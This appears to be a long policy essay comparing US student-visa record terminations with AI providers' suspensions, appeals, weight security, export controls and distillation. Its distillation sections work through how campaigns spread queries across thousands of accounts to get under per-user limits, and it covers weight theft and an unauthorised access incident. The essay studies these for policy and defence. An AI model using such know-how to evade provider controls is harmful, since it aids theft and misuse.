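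In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites an official's estimate that the government itself terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025. It had terminated about six in 2024. Officials had previously kept this power for emergencies, such as a school calling about a student who was threatening to kill a teacher.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate in Texas, lost her student record on 4 April. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and she got the charge dismissed by completing an awareness course and community service. Under the regulations, a crime ends a student's status only if it leads to a conviction, involves violence and carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Her case met none of these conditions, and the government's spreadsheet listed the charge as "DISMISSED".

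She had no warning and no chance to reply. The stated reason was that she had been "identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked". She couldn't tell from the "and/or" which of the two had happened, and she had to guess which arrest the government meant.

Andre Watson, the Homeland Security official who testified about the search, said that staff had reviewed the matches case by case. If so, the review seems to have spared only about one in seven people, assuming that nearly all the 5,500 terminations came from the list of 6,400. The plaintiff in *Patel v. Lyons* lost his record even though he had only a speeding ticket, which he had disclosed when he applied for his visa. At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), the judge described one email that listed the people and another that said "get rid of them all".

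Lack of time doesn't explain this. At ten minutes a record, ten people could have read all 6,400 in under three weeks. A search that fast is useful for finding cases to examine, but the government treated a match as a finding that the student had broken the rules.

Watson said the terminations were only a "red flag" to make universities check whether a student was still complying. According to WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*, Judge Ana Reyes replied that ICE could have contacted the universities instead, and said the students got "zero due process". The government also argued that terminating a record doesn't end a student's status, since generally only an immigration judge or USCIS can do that. In Bushireddy's case, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected this argument, partly because Homeland Security's own website told students with terminated records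 to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately.

### What the courts could and couldn't repair

Students sued across the country, and many won emergency orders. In *Doe v. Noem* (2025), five Rutgers University students and a recent graduate obtained a restraining order in New Jersey. On 25 April the government reactivated the records, including those of students who hadn't sued. On 22 May Judge Jeffrey White, in California, issued a nationwide injunction that barred the government from reversing the reinstatements or trying to deport the students. *Reason* quotes him as saying that the "overwhelming majority of courts" had found such students likely to win.

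The day after it reactivated the records, the department issued a new policy. Under the key passage, reproduced by AIP, ICE can terminate a record once it has confirmed that the State Department has revoked the visa, and is to take steps towards removal. The government can therefore reach much the same result by revoking the visa first. ICE can also terminate a record on "evidence" that a student has failed to maintain status, and Sooknanan pointed out that the policy sets no further safeguards for deciding what counts.

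She ruled in March 2026 that the termination of Bushireddy's record was arbitrary and capricious, and barred the government from terminating it again for any reason outside the statute and regulations. The mass terminations had not resumed by then, but other lawsuits continued. In July a federal court in Oakland refused to dismiss one of them, according to Courthouse News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026).

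Reinstatement only partly restored students' position. SEVIS keeps a permanent history, so Bushireddy's record still shows the termination. The State Department also left the visas revoked. A reinstated student can stay and study, but one who goes home for a visit needs a new visa from the same department to return.

The State Department has since revoked visas much faster. KTVU's *Trump administration revokes more than 100,000 visas in first year back* reports that it revoked 40,000 visas in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2025, including about 8,000 from students. The Express Tribune's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026) reports that the total since January 2025 passed 175,000 by 10 August 2026 and 300,000 by 20 October. The daily pace over those ten weeks was more than five times the average before 10 August.

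Much of the jump may not involve students. In August the administration was preparing to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had sought asylum, according to OPB's *U.S. set for largest mass visa revocation in history* (2026). The October total doesn't count students separately.

The stated reasons for revoking visas are hard to check. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reports that the State Department attributed most revocations to "law enforcement encounters", which can include arrests without a conviction. The department described individual cases but gave no evidence or identifying details. Some people lost visas for comments on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, so the department's discretion extends well beyond crime and immigration violations.

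### Keys, accounts and whole organisations

An AI provider can withdraw access almost instantly. If it revokes a key, the next request with that key fails, though the customer can carry on with another. Suspending an account locks out one person, while suspending an organisation locks out everyone in it, whether or not they did anything wrong.

Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban a user for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaking its terms of service, or opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can still log in to appeal, and can usually download at least some of their data. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for "unusual activity", a member in good standing sees a notice and can request a review. Anthropic can also warn API customers based on the amount of violating activity across their whole account, so a company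 that builds a product on Claude may be warned because of what its users do.

OpenAI can also take milder steps than a ban, including warnings and limits on access. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may notify" users of its reasons, which does not commit it to doing so.

On Friday 17 April 2026, more than 60 people at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that an email mentioned a policy violation without saying what it was, and that the only way to appeal was through a Google Form. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections to other software they relied on for daily work. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours and called the suspension a false positive. By then the chief executive's complaint on X had attracted wide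 attention, so the case doesn't show how long a company would have waited without that publicity.

On 5 June, OpenAI wrongly suspended many users' accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that engineers began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced the mistake within two hours. They reported restoring access by 19:09, then found more affected users, and closed the incident after nearly 17 hours. OpenAI looked for the affected users itself, so they didn't all have to win separate appeals.

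### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. The table compares these figures with earlier ones. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025), and the late 2025 appeal figures come from a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which cites the company's report.

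| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

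These rates are approximate because Anthropic rounds its counts, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

About one appeal in ten succeeded in early 2026, up from about one in thirty. The bans may have become less accurate, or reviewers more generous. A few faulty sweeps could also have produced many of the reversals. Readers can't tell from the published totals which explanation is right.

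These figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If users who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The first figure is probably closer, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers may reject good appeals. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having people re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

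OpenAI's figures don't allow the same calculation. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, and no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also publishes separate data for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts some warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content, so those figures wouldn't give an accurate rate either.

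### Comparing the mistakes

A wrongful termination can harm a student far more than a wrongful ban usually harms a user. Bushireddy had moved across the world and paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to build a career. Another student had his record terminated two months before his first child was due, over a traffic incident for which prosecutors never charged him. Banned users don't have to leave their homes, and most can switch to another company's model the same day.

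A company's mistake can still affect many people who share an account. Belo lost at most about 60 working days, assuming none of its 60 employees could work for a day. Losing access for 15 hours might matter much more at the Portuguese hospital if the security team was using the model to contain an attack. Even if one employee has misused the model, suspending the whole hospital's access would be a poor response when the provider can identify that person's account.

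### Warning people or acting first

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court set out a general test for how much process a government owes a person. A court weighs what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. The test binds only governments, but it is a sensible guide for private companies too.

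On this test, the 2025 terminations look very hard to defend. The students stood to lose a great deal, and the match was poor evidence. A letter asking for the outcome of the case would have cost almost nothing. Nothing about a shoplifting charge dismissed two years earlier required action that day. (Sooknanan didn't decide the constitutional claim, because Bushireddy had already won on ordinary administrative law.)

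The case for acting first is much stronger when someone is using a model to cause harm right now. OpenAI has banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms, according to The Star's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A day's notice would give these users time to find more victims and open new accounts. The provider also can't take back answers it has already given.

A simple model shows when it makes sense to suspend an account before asking questions. Let *q* be the chance that the account is malicious, *h* the damage it would do per hour, and *n* the hours of notice. Let *w* be the hourly cost to an honest customer of losing access, and *r* the hours the provider takes to correct a mistake. Acting first is better when

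*qhn* > (1 − *q*)*wr*.

Suppose 4% of flagged accounts are malicious, roughly as in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, and the alternative is 24 hours' notice. The condition then reduces to *h* > *rw*. If corrections take 15 hours, as Belo's did, the condition holds only if a malicious account does more than 15 times as much damage per hour as a suspension costs an honest customer per hour. If corrections take one hour, the hourly damage only has to exceed the hourly cost. A provider that wants to act first should therefore invest in fast appeals.

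Staffing appeals looks feasible. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would occupy a little over 70 full-time reviewers for six months. Reviewers could take appeals from organisations and specialist users first, since a mistake in those cases is likely to stop more important work.

For problems that aren't urgent, such as an expired security certificate or an old conversation that may have broken a rule, the provider can write and wait for an answer before acting, as a Canadian officer does. In an emergency, it can suspend only as much access as is needed to stop the harm, usually one key or one person's account, and explain immediately afterwards. It should suspend a whole organisation only if it can't tell who is responsible or the organisation itself seems to be involved.

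The explanation has to be specific enough for the user to respond to. "You violated our policy" is not specific enough, and neither was the notice Bushireddy received. The provider could give the date, the account and the type of activity, for example an attempt to write ransomware on 3 May. An attacker already knows what they asked for, so these details reveal little about how the classifier works. A hospital administrator could use them to find the employee responsible or show that the work was an authorised test.

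The appeal should also go to someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't just rerun the same classifier. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals after a bug had deactivated accounts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the bug and asked affected users to open a ticket. The thread doesn't show that the rejected appeals were valid, but a reviewer who doesn't know about such a bug could easily reject valid appeals.

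Under the EU's Digital Services Act, some users can challenge certain moderation decisions through the company's complaint system and then take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision isn't binding. OpenAI lists ChatGPT among the services its report under the Act covers, but not the API that business customers build on. Those customers could ask for an outside reviewer in their contracts. The reviewer would need access to the logs and the power to restore the account, since a reviewer who could only make recommendations would leave a customer such as a hospital waiting for the company to agree.

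## What stays with the user after access ends

Closing an account stops future requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. A provider can restore a wrongly suspended account the same day, but if it bans a user too late, the user may already have a copy of the model, a store of its answers, or a skill they didn't have before. A student whose permit ends also keeps the skills they learned, and neither Canada nor the United States tries to take them back. How far student visas can serve as a model for AI access depends largely on how closely what users keep resembles what students keep.

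### A copy of the model

Suppose the Portuguese hospital downloads an open-weight model, and the developer later regrets letting hospitals have it. The developer has no account to close, and the hospital can ignore any safer version the developer publishes.

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position, without having paid to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a thief could have generated around 150 million words for $1,000. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from them.

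RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, a form of conditional access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, so even applicants Meta turned down could get them.

A stolen copy of a model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief trains it further, while the developer's own models improve. This is some comfort to a company worried about competitors, but much less to anyone worried about pathogens, because a model that could help make a pathogen when it was stolen can still help months later.

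### Security levels for weights

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Large model files are slow to steal over a network, which helps the defender. RAND expected the largest models to take up terabytes. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives its staff a fair chance of noticing. But RAND lists 38 ways to attack, including bribery and armed break-ins, and limiting network traffic doesn't stop a thief from carrying the file out on a disk.

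Security level 5 is still mostly an aim. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first version published in May, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, a determined intelligence service could probably steal a model's weights even when the company bars that country's citizens from using the model.

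The same article mentions a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The report describes people using the model, and a company can cut off users once it finds them. If they had copied the model file, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using it.

### What export controls can still reach

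RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once the developer has published it, so the key decision is whether to publish. The US government has mostly left that decision to developers, and its secret August framework exempts open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

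Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews mean little unless a government can ban a dangerous model that fails one. It responds to the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because people share published weights around the world in minutes. The article compares the objection to the gun lobby's slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

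Gun laws can work even if police don't seize every gun, and a ban on a model could work even if some copies remain. But seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, while deleting a copy of a model changes very little if someone else can download another. A ban would do more against casual users than against a state or a well-funded gang. It could still be worthwhile, because there are many casual users and some are dangerous.

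Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints, the most obvious of which is computing power. Few people own machines that can run a frontier-size model, so most users rent them or pay a company to host the model. A government can regulate the companies that provide these services. The November 2026 chip rule already works this way for Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power abroad.

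The government can also restrict the developer. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying it with controlled goods without a licence. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration was almost certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Axios reports that officials had also considered letting American firms host Chinese models only if the firms guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Listing a company may slow its next model, but it doesn't affect weights the company has already published. A hospital that has those weights can keep using them.

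Uren reports that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would also apply only to models that nobody has published yet.

### Answers, code and discovered flaws

A user of a hosted model gets its answers but never its weights. Just Security treats the answers as a separate national security problem, which remains whatever a government does about weights.

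Suppose Anthropic withdraws the hospital's access after a year of security work. The team still has a list of flaws in its infusion pumps, a script that demonstrates one of them, and the corrected code for its own systems. The corrected code is harmless, but the list and the script remain dangerous until the pumps' supplier fixes the flaws and every hospital installs the fix. Anthropic can't do either of those things. This is a good reason for a provider to insist on prompt disclosure to the supplier while the hospital still has access, because the provider can then threaten to withdraw it.

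The provider could also require deletion in the contract. An honest hospital would comply, except for some records it would have to keep to show that its pumps are safe. But the provider would have almost no way to detect a hospital that signed a certificate of deletion and kept a copy.

Some outputs are tools that can make new things after the user's access ends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins, and then software to design new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same software could have helped design poisons. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional limits, but the researcher presumably still has the catalogue and the software. Anthropic's biology classifier had let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built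 it to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone can't handle work like this, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

That conclusion seems right, and it is close to the British minister's argument for security checks on foreign researchers. A provider that can't take an answer back has to do most of its checking before giving it.

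### Training another model on the answers

One answer is worth little to a competitor, but millions are enough for distillation. A developer sends prompts *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on to a strong model, the teacher, and saves its answers *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The developer then adjusts the weights *θ* of a weaker model, the student, to make those answers more probable. In the simplest version this means making the following sum as small as possible:

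−Σ log *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

This formula depends on the teacher only through its saved answers, so the developer can train any number of models on the same file even after closing or losing its account.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when someone else does it secretly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

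Anthropic's September report attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi. The total is about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. Some of the growth may come from better detection, and the periods don't match, but February's bans and publicity clearly didn't end the practice.

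### Why a limit on each user misses this

A provider might hope to prevent distillation by limiting how much each user can ask. Dividing Anthropic's exchanges by its accounts shows the difficulty.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Period not given |
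| Moonshot, over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
| One Zhipu operation, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest days | 3 million a day | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |

A student revising for an exam might ask six questions a day, and a programmer whose coding tool sends a request at every step could send even a few hundred. These figures are averages, so some accounts must have sent more, but a limit low enough to catch the Moonshot accounts would stop a great many honest customers.

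If a group wants *N* exchanges in *D* days and the provider allows each account *L* a day, the group needs

*N*/(*LD*)

accounts. Suppose the 16 million exchanges took place over 90 days. With a limit of 100 a day, the laboratories would have needed about 1,800 accounts. With a limit of 10, which would make Claude nearly useless for programming, they would have needed about 18,000. They had 24,000.

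The cost to the group is the number of accounts multiplied by the cost of each, so a limit works much better if every account needs a verified person or organisation behind it. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups after the February campaigns. By September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations can use. Vetting is probably part of the reason, though the laboratories may have got what they wanted from the public models.

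A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. Tri-Valley University is a reasonable comparison, because a single student record with a Sunnyvale address looked normal, but half the university's students were listed at the same apartment. A provider sees only its own accounts, however, just as a school's officials see only their own students. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommended that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see.

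Some of the answers reach people who never had an account. Anthropic reports that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from apps and services that people used to access the model. Banning SenseTime would not have stopped those purchases. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Vetting that starts with the account holder doesn't cover those customers either.

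### How much distillation transfers

A distilled model learns from a sample of the teacher's answers rather than copying the teacher itself. How much it picks up depends on the student model, the prompts and the computing power available for training. But Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contained little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards did not carry over.

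If this is right, it weakens the case for limits based on purpose. A classifier can block questions about viruses while the model answers millions of questions about code, and the general reasoning in those answers would still make the student model better at biology. Anthropic has published few details of these experiments and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because good reasoning helps with almost any technical subject.

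The American agencies consider distillation more important than Anthropic does. They describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, name six companies that have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware. Researchers at Brookings, whom Just Security cites, say only that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to the frontier with much less computing power. If the agencies are right, stopping distillation would slow the Chinese companies far more than the Brookings view suggests. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the laboratories could do.

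Two claims in the advisory are puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. It also states that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report describes only one distillation case involving Fable, in which Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so both accounts could be true, but it would be odd for Anthropic to leave out Moonshot's more successful attempt.

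China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Anthropic and the agencies have published totals and some attribution methods, but not the logs outsiders would need to check them. The evidence for large, organised campaigns is still fairly convincing because several American companies have reported similar activity. The exact counts and each laboratory's share are less certain.

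A provider can make its answers less useful for training before sending them. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which gives a model trained on its answers less to imitate. This applies to all customers, and they can know about it. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. That would spoil some training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Fable because of this problem.

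### What a graduate takes home

The engineering student also keeps their engineering skills, even though they can lose their job and their right to stay in the United States if their SEVIS record is terminated.

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 to study at MIT, took a doctorate at Caltech and helped to found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, it kept him in the country for five years, reportedly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Withdrawing his clearance had stopped him from learning new secrets, but he already knew enough about rockets to lead that work.

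Few foreign students go on to do what Qian did, and many never go home. CSET found that about 77% of those who earned American STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in early 2017, as were about 90% of the Chinese graduates. A rule that pushes graduates out therefore also sends more knowledge abroad.

Those who do return home bring skills whose value depends on the resources there. Shi, Liu and Wang (*Science*, 2023) studied young scientists who returned to China under a government recruitment programme. The returnees published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. They might have achieved much less in a country that couldn't offer them a laboratory. Someone who steals model weights also needs expensive computers to use them, but doesn't need a team of people willing to help.

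American law mostly lets this kind of knowledge leave the country. A 1985 presidential directive set the policy that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any results it wants to control. Export rules therefore exempt technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers are free to publish it and intend to. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston needs no licence to help invent a publishable chip design, but a company would need one to show the student a secret design. The exemption generally ends if the university lets a sponsor restrict publication, and it doesn't cover controlled designs that a company brings into the laboratory.

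The reasoning is much like RAND's about published weights, since there is little point in guarding something that anyone can read. But the student takes home more than the paper contains, including which approaches failed and how to tell when a measurement has gone wrong. The exemption allows this for the sake of open research. A developer who publishes weights accepts a similar loss of control, but the file, unlike the paper, contains everything someone needs to run the model.

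### Slow copies and fast ones

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that some of the most valuable knowledge in AI is less safe in a person's head than in a file. They studied techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company can lock model weights on a server, but these techniques are also in documents, messages and researchers' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

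Protecting what researchers know from the most capable states would mean restricting the researchers themselves. At the top level of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme, staff could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. A laboratory might find a few people willing to accept those conditions. No university could impose them on its foreign students, and it would be strange to want to, since students come to take the knowledge away.

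Most skills spread more slowly than a clever technique. If a graduate can train three other people to the same level in four years, and each of them can do the same, 16 people will have the skill after eight years. If everyone who holds a two-terabyte file of weights keeps sending it to one new person at a time over a one-gigabit connection, 16 identical copies will exist after about 18 hours. A graduate can also forget, change careers or refuse to help. The difference between a student and a set of weights is therefore one of degree, though it is very large.

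Hosted access can be easier to undo than an education, though. A student has to learn to do the work, while someone who hands the work to a model may learn very little. Anthropic reports that a political activist with stolen access keys attacked several organisations in a campaign that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Cutting off the activist's access also removes most of their ability, at least until they find another model. Expelling a trained hacker from a computer science course would achieve much less.

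The table lists what a provider or government recovers by withdrawing permission, and what it would have to rely on for whatever it can't recover.

| What the person has | What withdrawal undoes | What remains | What can still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future use of a hosted model | All use through that account | The chance to return under another name | Identity checks, and looking at related accounts together |
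| Stored answers, code and flaws | Nothing | Every saved copy | Fixing the flaws |
| A distilled model | The supply of new answers through that account | The trained model, and the saved answers to train others | Controls on chips and on companies that host the model |
| Held weights | Nothing, apart from the developer's updates and support | The whole model, with safeguards the holder can remove | Controls on chips and on companies that host the model |
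| A graduate's skill | Further teaching, and the right to work in the host country | The skill, until it fades or goes out of date | Very little, unless the graduate agreed to keep secrets |

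## Where refused students and users go instead

Students refused by one country can apply to another, and users refused one AI model can try a different one, so the effect of a refusal depends on what else they can get. Canada and the United States have both taken in far fewer new students since 2024, so there are figures on how students respond when a country becomes harder to enter. There is much less evidence on AI, and most of it is what people said around the June 2026 shutdown.

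### Canada's cap

In January 2024, after applications had more than doubled in four years, Canada announced a limit on how many study permit applications it would process. Its immigration department, IRCC, expected to approve about a quarter fewer new permits that year than in 2023, but approvals fell by two-thirds. The figures below come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Les réformes du Programme des étudiants étrangers* (2026), the French edition of Karen Hogan's audit.

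| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new permits | 792,200 | 363,007 | 134,195 |
| Approved | 456,690 | 149,559 | 50,370 |
| Approval rate | 58% | 41% | 38% |
| Approvals IRCC had forecast | | 348,900 | 255,360 for the full year |

Hogan's figures leave out primary and secondary schools and count applications by the date they arrived. ICEF Monitor, a trade publication, gives a higher total of 267,890 new permits for 2024, still nearly 100,000 below IRCC's target.

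Most of the drop came from people not applying. At the 2023 approval rate, the 2024 applications would have produced about 209,000 permits. By that measure, the fall in applications explains four-fifths of the drop and stricter decisions explain the rest. Counting the stricter decisions first lowers the share explained by applications to just under three-fifths. The cap itself can't have stopped most of these people, at least by 2025, when the provinces used less than half of the places IRCC had given them.

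Nobody knows exactly what did stop them. IRCC never tested whether its reforms had reduced applications or approval rates. Hogan's auditors examined two possible reasons for the lower approval rate, and neither fully explained it. Schools confirmed nearly all the acceptance letters as genuine, so the new letter check led to few refusals. Refusals for lack of money did rise in 2024, but they had risen fastest between 2022 and 2023, before Canada raised the amount students had to show. Canada also closed a fast-track stream that had mostly served Indian applicants, and India's share of new permit holders fell from 51.6% in 2023 to 8.1% in 2025. With so many changes in two years, it isn't possible to isolate the cap's effect.

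The effect on colleges is clearer. Statistics Canada's *Estimating the international student population in Canada using administrative data* (2026) gives preliminary estimates that public institutions had 29% fewer full-time foreign students in 2025/26 than two years before. The number of new foreign students fell by 75% at colleges and 46% at universities. CTV News (2026) reported hundreds of suspended programmes and thousands of lost jobs at Ontario's colleges. Total enrolment at one of them, Fanshawe, had fallen by about 40%. This was partly the province's choice, because it kept 22 of its 23 universities at their 2023 application levels but only 11 of its 24 colleges.

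Canada's new student arrivals fell from 292,885 in 2024 to 115,005 in 2025. University arrivals fell from about 88,000 to about 46,000, so Canada also lost nearly half of the students it most wanted. IRCC defends the results, crediting lower immigration with easing rents. It also told CTV that it was now attracting "higher quality students", since universities' share of new arrivals rose from 30% to 40%.

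The shortfall has continued. Canada's target for 2026 was 155,000 new students, and 22,405 arrived in the first half of the year. Most students arrive for the autumn term, but Immigration.ca, an immigration advice site, calculates that arrivals were 82% lower than in the same months of 2024. If the rest of 2026 follows the pattern of 2024, the total will be a little over 50,000. The government is keeping its cap for 2027 at 309,670 applications, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada keeps 2027 student visa application limit steady, plans fewer new arrivals* (2026).

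Canada wanted fewer students, so it can count some of this as success. But an AI company that vets people to keep out criminals has no reason to want fewer honest users. If it tracks only its refusal rate, it could miss a much larger group who read the requirements and never applied.

### The United States

New foreign enrolments at American colleges fell from 277,118 to 228,123 in 2025/26 (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*). The total number of foreign students fell by only 3% (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*), but that total includes 335,785 people in practical training, most of whom have already graduated. That group grew by 14%. Without it, the total fell by about 8%.

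In a survey of 809 institutions in autumn 2026, new foreign enrolments were down another 15%, and total foreign enrolment was down 9%. If those institutions are typical, the country now takes in about 30% fewer new foreign students than two years ago.

The survey also asked colleges with falling numbers for reasons, and they could name several. According to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026), 88% cited the visa application process, 70% travel restrictions, 60% students enrolling in other countries, and 45% cost. These are administrators' opinions, but they fit the timing, since the drop followed the mass terminations of student records and new limits on travel.

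But new enrolments had already fallen by 7% the year before, as The EDU Ledger's *Decline in International Student Enrollment Signals Growing Crisis for U.S. Higher Ed* notes. Another 7% fall would have brought them to about 258,000. The actual figure was 30,000 lower, so on this crude estimate about three-fifths of the 2025/26 drop went beyond the existing decline, and policy may not have caused all of that. The restrictions also didn't deter everyone, since nine of the 25 countries that send the most students sent record numbers.

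The loss of foreign students' money is easier to see at individual colleges than across the whole country. *Fewer international students, billions at stake* (Walker, 2026) cites an estimate from NAFSA, an association of international educators, that foreign students' contribution to the economy fell by $3 billion, or 7%, to about $40 billion. The University of North Texas is cutting four master's programmes and dozens of minors while facing a $45 million deficit. A university like Harvard can draw on its endowment, but small colleges often can't.

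It is uncertain where the missing students went, because the survey covers colleges and doesn't show whether they chose another country or stayed at home. Canada, the nearest alternative, was also admitting far fewer foreign students. The University of Toronto, Canada's best-known university, may still have gained some, since it expected 9% more foreign students this autumn.

### Foreign reactions to the June shutdown

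On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two newest models offline, showing foreign customers how suddenly they could lose an American model. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the shutdown "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models". He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

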